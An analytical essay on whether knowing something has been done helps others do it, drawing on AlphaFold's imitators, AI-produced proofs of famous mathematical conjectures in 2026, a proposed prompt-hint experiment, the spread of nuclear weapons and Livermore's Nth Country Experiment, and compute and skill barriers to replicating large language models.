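OpenFold's replication of AlphaFold 2 depended on DeepMind's released weights, the fullest level of disclosure, as well as on the description of the method. Part of AlphaFold 2's training data consists of protein shapes that an earlier version of the network predicted. Training that version again would have cost too much, so the OpenFold team used the released weights to predict the shapes.

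Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organise the protein structure prediction contest CASP, credit AlphaFold methods with a huge jump in the accuracy of predicted complexes between 2020 and 2022 (*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 2025). By 2024 the large majority of entries, especially the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. The best group did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, using AlphaFold technology and preparing the related sequences more carefully. Baker's group had come close to AlphaFold 2 without its code, but once the code was available, dozens of groups could build on it.

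### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules bound to proteins. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode but not the code itself. DeepMind also provided a web server, which limited how many predictions each user could make and which molecules they could include. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting to the missing code. DeepMind promised to release it within six months and did so on 11 November, but gave the model weights only to academics who asked for them.

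By then others had built substitutes. Baidu described HelixFold3 at the end of August and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. In September Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 and reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of how well a system places small molecules on proteins, compared with the 76% DeepMind had published. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 six days after DeepMind's release, reported a similar level of accuracy, and allowed anyone to retrain it or use it commercially. The developers measured these results themselves, and a one-point difference means little.

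Kryshtafovych and colleagues report an independent test from the same summer, the 2024 CASP, in which AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every participating group at predicting where drug-like molecules bind. The paper had been out for a few months at most, so withholding the code protected a real but short-lived advantage.

Chai-1 followed AlphaFold 3 in four months, whereas OpenFold took 16 months to follow AlphaFold 2, even though its team could check its work against DeepMind's prediction code and weights. One likely reason is that AlphaFold 3's followers had public training code, public data and people who had practised on AlphaFold 2. A start-up with investors can also move faster than an academic collaboration.

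### Was the field about to get there anyway?

A sceptic can point to progress at earlier contests. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best median score rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018, according to Bouatta and colleagues. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best group's precision on a related task, predicting which distant parts of a chain touch, rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, and that accuracy improved across the field.

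University groups had also been working along similar lines. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu et al., 2019) describes a University of Missouri system that used deep learning to predict distances and placed third of 98 entries in 2018. DeepMind won the hardest category that year with the first AlphaFold. In January 2020, about 13 months after those results, Baker's group published trRosetta, which beat the 2018 entries on the same test proteins. DeepMind's paper on the first AlphaFold came out the same month, so Baker's group had already caught up with one DeepMind result before reading the full account of it.

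Most of the five ideas were public too. Attention networks dated from 2017, and other researchers had published the rotation-respecting kind in 2020. Jumper and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to predict positions in space directly.

If the best score on the hardest proteins had kept rising at its 2016–2018 rate, it would have reached about 78 in 2020 and 97 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, about a year ahead of that trend. The trend is based on only two scores, and the 2018 one was DeepMind's, so it probably overstates how fast other groups were improving.

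The evidence from CASP14 points the other way. The best precision at predicting contacts rose only from 74.4% in 2018 to 75.1% in 2020, although the leading methods had come to depend less on having many related sequences. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the contest's totals, which measure how far each team stood above the average entry, as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for Baker's group. AlphaFold 2 had this lead despite what *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes as major improvements by other groups. Earlier systems that predicted positions directly, as AlphaFold 2 did, had been less accurate than traditional ones, so a reasonable researcher could have dropped that approach in 2020 and returned to it after DeepMind's talk.

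An experiment by Ahdritz and colleagues suggests that the others didn't lack data. They trained OpenFold briefly on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number, and it scored 0.64 on a measure where the first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest. Biologists had measured far more than 1,000 structures years before anyone built such a system, so the design was probably what was missing. But the experiment relied on large modern databases of related sequences, which weren't available in earlier decades.

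Most likely, the field was approaching AlphaFold 2's accuracy but no other group was about to reach it. The demonstration and the talk probably saved Baker's group a year or more. It is unclear how much of that came from the scores alone, because the team heard the five ideas at the same conference.

The answer is less clear for Go. Zen took four years to go from a four-stone handicap to a three-stone one, so the old methods did not seem close to beating a champion. At least one other company was already trying neural networks, with its program Darkforest. Strong programs then appeared in quick succession, but their builders had DeepMind's papers from the beginning, so their speed is better evidence for the value of a published method than for the effect of the match.

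AlphaFold 2 has led to much less progress on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. CASP's organisers added RNA to the contest in 2022, hoping that researchers could adapt the methods that had worked for proteins. In the 2024 contest, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best deep-learning entries were still no better than traditional ones, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. The teams knew that deep learning had worked for proteins and had the papers and code, but they had few examples to learn from, since the public archive holds only 1,664 RNA structures, by Ahdritz and colleagues' count.

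## Do AI systems solve a problem more easily when told that it has been solved?

David Baker's group heard AlphaFold 2's scores and the ideas behind them at the same conference, and nobody can rerun the following year without the conference. With an AI model, a researcher can make that kind of comparison by posing a problem with and without a sentence saying that somebody has solved it. If she starts a fresh session each time, the model carries nothing over between attempts, so she can repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

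Mathematics suits such a trial because the problems are precise and people can check a proposed proof, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out when it announced one of its results. In many cases a computer can check the proof, using a language such as Lean. A model therefore gains nothing if it only sounds more confident after being told that a problem has been solved.

"Possible" means something slightly different for a conjecture than it did for the bomb, which might have turned out to be unbuildable. Nearly every conjecture is either true or false, so an answer exists, but until the conjecture is settled nobody knows which answer is right or whether a proof is within reach. Being told that somebody has settled it therefore gives the solver feasibility knowledge, and being told that somebody has disproved it also gives direction knowledge, because the solver can then look for a counterexample instead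 of a proof.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a scaled grid, which gave a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014.

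OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, and had been trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), who checked and simplified the argument, write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated it "in one shot". OpenAI then ran its models on the problem repeatedly with varying amounts of compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the unreleased model succeeded only about half the time even with the most compute.

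Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, to find a disproof too. According to *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective whose author read the whole transcript, Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist who had commented on the proof for OpenAI, passed the result on. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model's contribution was to make such discoveries easier. The essay compares the hint to the feather that the elephant in *Dumbo* thinks he needs to fly, and concludes that the only thing known for sure about the new model is that it can do without the hint.

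### How much a hint like Ma's could be worth

Gowers had once spent a little time on the unit distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. His research group informally measures how hard a proof is by the length, in bits, of the hint an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert without a k-bit hint could still try all 2^k possible hints, so each extra bit doubles the number of hints to try.

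The hint "look for a counterexample" would be worth one bit if a proof and a counterexample seemed equally likely. Gowers argues that it should count for more here, because most experts thought a counterexample unlikely. Suppose a mathematician thought a counterexample had a one-in-ten chance and divided her time accordingly. After the hint she would spend all her time on counterexamples, ten times as much as before, which raises λ tenfold in the simple model and makes the hint worth about 3.3 bits.

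Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says that to find the construction a human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture although Erdős believed it, expect a generalised version of his grid to work, and know enough of a distant branch of number theory to finish. News of a disproof gives a reason to do the first two, and a language model has probably read the number theory. The remaining step is deciding to generalise the grid, and a person could easily decide against it. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because, as Understanding AI quotes him, such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He might have persisted if he had known that a counterexample existed.

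An expert who heard the news would still have had a lot to do. Gowers asked Sawin what else an expert would need, and Sawin suggested a much more specific hint about which number systems to use. He doubted that even that hint would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

### What Ma's trial leaves open

Neither account of Ma's trial mentions a run without the hint or gives a count of failed attempts. If simply asked to prove or refute the conjecture, GPT-5.5 Pro might have found the disproof one time in three, or never, and the transcript of the run with the hint would look the same.

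The model may also have seen the answer, though probably not in its training data, because Noga Alon mentions in the companion paper that he had already tried GPT-5.5 Pro. A web search is a likelier source, but neither account says whether the model could search the web. In the last step, Ma chose which idea to expand. If Ma had read OpenAI's proof by then, that choice gave the model direction knowledge, although Ma never described the method.

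A team at Google removed one of these doubts. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many copies of a model, has some of them attack the others' proposals, and carries the surviving ideas forward. After OpenAI's announcement, the team ran it on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. They call this independent rediscovery, but in describing the run they don't say whether the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false. They also report only one run. Even if the model didn't know the problem had been solved, the researchers did, which gave them good reason to let it continue for 15 rounds.

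These cases at least show that the news wasn't essential, since OpenAI's unreleased model succeeded without it. They leave open whether the news can substitute for a better model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* gives an idea of how much a better model can help. In it, a researcher named Dobriban recounts that GPT-5.5 had failed on the same problem after about 20 hours with several agents.

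### The fluid equations

In September 2026, the question of how much a hint helps led to a dispute over credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that they predict infinite speeds. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that they can.

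The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a statement alleging that OpenAI had learned of his unpublished work. In his account, reported in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year using AI models to develop a method called forcing. On 15 August they used it to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blow up. They were still turning the computer-checked proof into readable mathematics when, Buckmaster says, rumours of their work reached OpenAI. He says OpenAI already had a team on the problem, then concentrated on forcing, and produced the full result with a single prompt sent "in the past few days".

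OpenAI denies this. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, told reporters that its model had already solved the Euler problem by an entirely different method. He agreed that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's and that the model had found it over the preceding weekend. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he emphatically denied any influence, saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Buckmaster had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and wondered whether his private prompts had played a part. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem.

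The dates don't settle the matter. OpenAI says that its effort began on 1 September and that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, needed about 88 hours. If they finished late on Sunday 6 September, the run began on Thursday 3 September. Buckmaster says the rumours arrived in the week before his statement of 7 September, so the start date OpenAI gives is around the start of that week.

The forcing method was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked it out over the previous few years. It uses a term for an outside force on the fluid, which the Clay Institute includes in its statement of the problem but most experts leave out. Anybody could have tried it on the full equations. A rumour could have added the unpublished news that forcing had worked on the Euler equations. A follower would have learned from this that an answer was near and which known approach to try.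 In the simple model, a team in OpenAI's position would gain a great deal from such direction knowledge, because it could put all 10,000 agents on one method.

If Buckmaster is right, this is the clearest case in mathematics of a short message saving a follower a long search, though it would be weak evidence about the effect of knowing only that a problem can be solved. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached similar proofs from the same published idea within weeks, and the news had no effect. OpenAI's Euler proof gives its account some support, since a company that had just solved the simpler problem already had reason to think that the harder one could be solved. The main thing left to explain is why the method changed between the two problems. Either the published work on forcing or a rumour could account for the change. The most useful evidence would be the prompt itself, with its date,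 which would show whether anyone at OpenAI had told the model to try forcing. When The Next Web covered the dispute, no independent account had emerged.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next big result was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic released its own paper within two days.

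Anthropic probably had most of the work done before the announcement, because two days is very little time to find, check and write up such a proof. If so, it made the discovery independently. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since OpenAI's proof was public by then and a strong model might have quickly worked out a variant of it. The announcement may have hurried Anthropic into publishing, which is different from making the proof easier to find. Both companies also knew by then that AI had settled the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems. Those successes plausibly encouraged them to try other famous conjectures, in which case the demonstration that mattered was of what AI could do in general.

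Simpler proofs followed quickly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), posted on 28 October, already links to expositions by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their acknowledgement that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions, but that the main ideas were their own. All these people could read the full papers, so their speed shows how much a published proof helps, as KataGo and OpenFold showed for published methods.

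### What controlled studies have found

No published trial seems to have compared how well a model does on the same open problems when it is and isn't told that someone has solved them. Several studies come close, but most examine the opposite message, that a problem may have no solution.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models problems from a set of 313 solvable ones and 1,102 altered versions that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. Their prompts ranged from a plain request to a statement of what was wrong with the problem, with increasingly strong suggestions in between that it might be unsolvable. As the suggestions grew stronger, every model declined to answer more of the unsolvable problems, while refusals on the solvable ones stayed low.

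They also trained two simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, one to predict whether a problem was solvable and the other to predict whether the model would call it solvable. In Google's Gemma 4, the stronger suggestion changed only the second prediction in 55% of cases and only the first in 8%. In Llama 3.1, the mild suggestion changed only the second in 19% of cases and only the first in 18%. Overall, the suggestions affected what the models reported more than what they had worked out. If telling a model that a conjecture has been resolved has the same effect, the model might claim more proofs without finding more correct ones.

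Very small cues can have this effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) used pairs of problems, one sound and one made impossible by a flaw. Given a full warning, five models solved the sound problem and rejected the flawed one in 39 of 45 pairs. They did so in 38 pairs when they had no warning but the answer form included a place to report a defect. Experimenters who want a neutral prompt therefore have to check the answer format as well as the wording of the question.

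Asking a model to "prove" a statement also implies that the statement is true. *BrokenMath* (2025) and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) exploit this by altering true statements to make them false, asking models to prove them, and grading whether the models notice. A false report that somebody has proved a conjecture could mislead a model in the same way.

Hints about method don't always help either. In *MathAdv* (2026), written hints about the relevant mathematics helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models write Lean proofs, but substantially worsened the results of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model trained specially to write such proofs.

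Encouragement may matter as well, which makes Ma's kind of hint harder to interpret. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century, after a prompt that told it not to give up. Goedecke, in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models stop too early because they became able to solve such problems before they had learned that they could. On this view, telling a model that somebody has solved a problem keeps it working, much as it did for Collins's laser builders. But "you can do this" might work just as well, even though it doesn't tell the model that the problem has been solved.

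### An experiment that would measure the effect

A good trial would vary one sentence at a time:

| What the prompt adds to "prove or refute this" | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| "Keep going; you are able to do this" | Encouragement without news |
| "Somebody has settled this" | Feasibility knowledge |
| "Somebody has disproved this" (or proved it) | Feasibility and some direction |
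| The branch of mathematics that worked | More direction |
| "Somebody has settled this", when nobody has | How many false proofs the news produces |

The problems must be new to the model. They can come from mathematicians who have proved a result but not yet published it, as in First Proof, a test that supplies ten such questions at a time. They can also be conjectures settled since the model's training ended, provided the model can't search the web. Some answers should be proofs and others counterexamples, and Lean should check them wherever possible.

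Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) provide something close to the baseline in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They took 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute each one, passing the unresolved ones to stronger models. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The first attempt typically cost about a dollar. Some counterexamples, such as a network with a single point, only exploited careless wording, so the experimenter would have to check each statement first.

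The difficulty of the problems matters as much as their number. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems at the first attempt. If a hint doubled that rate, an experimenter would need about 5,800 attempts with the hint and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model solved a quarter of the problems without the hint and 40% with it, about 150 attempts in each group would be enough.

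The most informative result would be a model's success rate at each level of compute, with and without the hint. The ratio of compute needed for the same success rate would measure the hint's value, which could be compared directly with the value of a better model. By Gowers's reasoning about bits, if a model divides its effort evenly between proof and counterexample, learning which is right should be equivalent to at most a doubling of compute. A much larger gain would mean that the model had been neglecting one side or giving up early. Jenne and colleagues' models found more counterexamples than proofs, so they don't seem to neglect counterexamples on obscure conjectures. Famous conjectures could be different, because everything a model has read about them favors one answer.

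Researchers could start by repeating Ma's trial. Rybin estimates that an attempt as long as the original would cost at most $540 at GPT-5.5 Pro's prices, so 100 attempts with the hint and 100 without would cost at most about $108,000.

This would measure the effect on a model already working on a problem, but not the effect on the people who choose the problems. GPT-5.5 Pro was on sale before OpenAI's announcement, and Understanding AI asks what else such models could already do that nobody has thought to try. AI companies could investigate the effect on people's choices by counting, in their own records, how many users gave a model the unit distance problem in the month before 20 May and in the month after.

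## What stops those who know it can be done from doing it?

People can be certain that something works and still lack the resources to do it. Anyone who hears that a conjecture is false can look for the counterexample with a few hundred dollars of computing time, but most other demonstrations take far more to repeat. After Hiroshima, a government that wanted a bomb needed nuclear material, factories and thousands of workers. After GPT-3, a laboratory that wanted a similar model needed millions of dollars' worth of compute, and engineers who knew how to use it.

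### Skill that documents leave out

In a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge as well as physics. Unlike explicit knowledge, which survives on paper, this skill survives only while people practise it and teach it to others. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for two generations, the skill might die out. A government that wanted the weapons back would then nearly have to reinvent them, even if it had the old drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi were answering the common view that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb.

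MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from Los Alamos, where the physicists badly underestimated the work. A newspaper version of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

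MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer programs only approximate a real explosion, and that newcomers develop judgement by working with experienced colleagues. Dennis writes in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 designers that good.

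The designers had a reason to stress the importance of their judgement, since it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. But the few designers who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. During a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior people left the laboratories and the remaining staff came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that the calculations had severely underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the weapons.

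### Programmes that knew it could be done

If tacit knowledge matters, countries that knew a bomb was possible should still have struggled to build one, even if they had its design. The dates below are MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and several are approximate.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
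| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some papers left by Soviet advisers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the bomb that the Americans had tested in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, and an official wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. Early British plans for an atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the establishment had more than 5,000, of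 whom over 1,000 worked on weapons. By then the team had changed the design so much that it was no longer a copy.

Pakistan may have had even more help. American officials said China had given it the complete design of a successfully tested bomb, but it still needed several years to master part of the design. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Iraq had money, computers, published research and a great deal of imported equipment, but the program it started in the mid-1970s had not produced a bomb by 1991. Israel had destroyed its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled people.

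All these countries took longer than the United States, which had started without knowing that a bomb was possible. That isn't fair evidence against the strong claim, because the Americans spent on a scale that Britain, for one, couldn't match, and the dates include the time each country took to produce nuclear material, which usually needed far more people and money than design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the dates can't show how long design alone takes. The dates also can't show whether France or China would have started without the American example.

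The history of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids some of these difficulties. When it opened in 1952, it had access to American nuclear material and to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests still failed, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. The staff knew that a bomb could be built and had both the method and the material, so inexperience is a plausible explanation. But Livermore had also chosen to try unfamiliar designs, and the first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that these successes count against the idea that knowledge gained from experience stays within one laboratory.

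Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it. The programme fails more often at first and costs more, and the delay gives other governments time to respond.

Hydrogen bombs spread differently. The United States took seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of the four countries that followed took less. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that this step depends less on tacit knowledge. But they also note that doubts about feasibility helped delay the Americans, while the later countries could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work. A demonstration effect could therefore also explain the faster times.

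MacKenzie and Spinardi concede a limit to their own argument: skill can die out, but they find it hard to imagine people ceasing to believe that nuclear weapons are possible. They compare later programmes to children who have watched an older sibling learn to ride a bicycle. The children haven't acquired the skill, but they are less likely to decide after a few falls that riding is impossible. Later tests also showed what kinds of country could build a bomb, which Hiroshima had not. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, many people in France thought after the war that only a superpower could do it. The British test of 1952 weakened that belief, and the French government committed itself to a bomb in 1954. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they didn't need to be highly industrialised.

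### Three physicists and a library

By the 1960s American officials worried more about the "Nth country", whichever might be next to get the bomb, than about any particular country. In May 1964 the laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to find out how far such a country could get without secret information. It recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and knew nothing about weapon design. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left.

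They had to produce a credible design for a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily, using only published literature. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, they received security clearances because the "born secret" rule covered anything they worked out. To get experimental results, they wrote out what they wanted to test, and an intermediary passed this to weapon designers whose names they didn't know. The designers then calculated what would have happened (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, 2026).

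The organisers communicated with the three only in writing, because they feared that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give something away. Such a reaction at the right moment could have shown the three which direction to take.

The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three, partly because the physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the Americans had used in 1945. They found it a more interesting problem and thought it would be more useful to a country that wanted to keep developing weapons. They said they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. They had a complete design by the end of 1966 and staged an imaginary test of it in April 1967.

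Whether the bomb would have worked is still disputed. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, told the physicists it would have made an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. *Nth Country Experiment* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2019) summarises the doubts of F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein's *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) concluded that there was no evidence of success, because officials had removed every passage that could have settled the question.

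The records the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion a little. In a briefing, Frank listed the experiment's success as one of two facts that weren't secret, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Both statements come from people presenting the experiment to other officials, and neither gives the size of the explosion. The physicists seem to have gotten most of the way to a working design on paper without being able to tell how close they were.

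### What the experiment left out

The organisers deliberately limited the experiment to design, excluding engineering and manufacture, and the physicists never had to obtain any nuclear material. The report estimated that the plants to produce it would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Wellerstein says that a paper design is "nothing doing" next to producing the material and making the parts.

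The three physicists also weren't typical. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They had the laboratory's computers and received the results of experiments that a real country would have had to carry out itself.

Above all, the experiment had no comparison group. The physicists wrote that they had two advantages over the far more experienced wartime scientists: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read 20 years of later research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Dobson later named only the first as their big advantage, saying "we knew it could work." It is hard to see how he could have separated the effects of the two. By 1964 every physicist had heard of Hiroshima, so Livermore couldn't have recruited a second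 team without that knowledge.

Groves would have agreed with Dobson. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes his 1945 testimony that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that this told the world's scientists more than anything else could. Yet he also forecast that other countries would need a generation to build a bomb. He evidently thought that the most valuable information was still a small part of what a follower needed.

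In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Nautilus counts nine today. If three young physicists could get close to a bomb design using a library, a lack of design knowledge can't be what kept the number so low. The cost of the material and the political consequences of trying are more likely reasons.

### Compute and the people who can use it

Compute plays roughly the same role for a large language model as nuclear material does for a bomb. In his study of the laboratories that followed GPT-3, Cottier concluded that the difficulty of getting enough compute held them back more than anything else. He estimated that compute made up 87% (range 64% to 98%) of the combined cost of compute and salaries in a typical project. Every group that succeeded was able to spend about $1 million to $10 million on compute. Data cost at most a tenth as much.

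An item's share of the total cost doesn't show exactly how large a barrier it is. Salaries cover only the cost of employing people who already have the skills, and Cottier warned that training more of them takes time and money that his figure leaves out. He ranked machine-learning and engineering skill second among the barriers. Almost every successful group had a team of at least ten people. One researcher told him that a laboratory needs experts in spreading the work across many machines, and enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail. The researcher said the job takes less creativity than most people think, but the team has to understand what is going wrong and fix it, which is close to what the weapon designers called judgement.

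The two barriers are hard to tell apart when a project falls short. PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, was weaker than expected for its size because its developers hadn't trained it for long enough. Cottier thought they might have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they couldn't solve, and considered the three about equally likely.

EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters. The simplest explanation is that the cloud company sponsoring it had a limited budget and couldn't get enough chips during a shortage. Sid Black, one of the main developers, put the chance that the group had the necessary talent and lacked only compute at 40% to 50%, so he thought it at least as likely as not that compute wasn't the only problem. Cottier thought Black was too optimistic, because the group never attempted a full-size run and so never met the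 problems it would have caused. But he gave a better than 20% chance that, with enough compute from the beginning, the group would have produced a model like GPT-3 by February 2022.

The cloud company gave EleutherAI its compute because the company was starting up and wanted someone to test its machines. BigScience, which built BLOOM, received €3 million from French research agencies to train on a public supercomputer. A small group can therefore overcome the cost if a demonstration persuades somebody richer to pay. Cottier found that such sponsorship brought small groups roughly to where the leading laboratories had been in 2020.

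### How the barriers fall

The cost falls over time even if nobody sets out to help. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price of compute on AI chips halved about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which cuts it to about a thirteenth in two years. Language models seem to have followed a similar path. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, by an estimate the paper cites, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

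Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper AI training. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model. Because both happen at once, the developer with the most money usually reaches a new capability first, and by the time others reach it, that developer has a better model. The biggest spenders have also increased their budgets faster than anyone else and may keep their best methods private, which widens the gap.

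Staying ahead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so latecomers could catch up completely. A lead also gives limited protection against a dangerous capability, because someone who wants to do harm only has to reach a certain level, not beat the leader. The lead then gives everyone else time to prepare a defence.

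At the rate for image recognition, a follower with half the leader's budget would be six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 22 months behind. In 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only four to ten months, depending on the test. Either their developers spend much more than a tenth of what the leaders spend, or something besides falling prices is helping them. The savings Magic claims over DeepSeek's recipe suggest that better methods can outweigh a large difference in budget.

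Free software supplies some of the missing skill. A graduate student who had copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. Black found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them. Dennis describes the same change in biology. PCR, a technique for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment removes only part of the need for skill, since somebody still has to get the machines working together.

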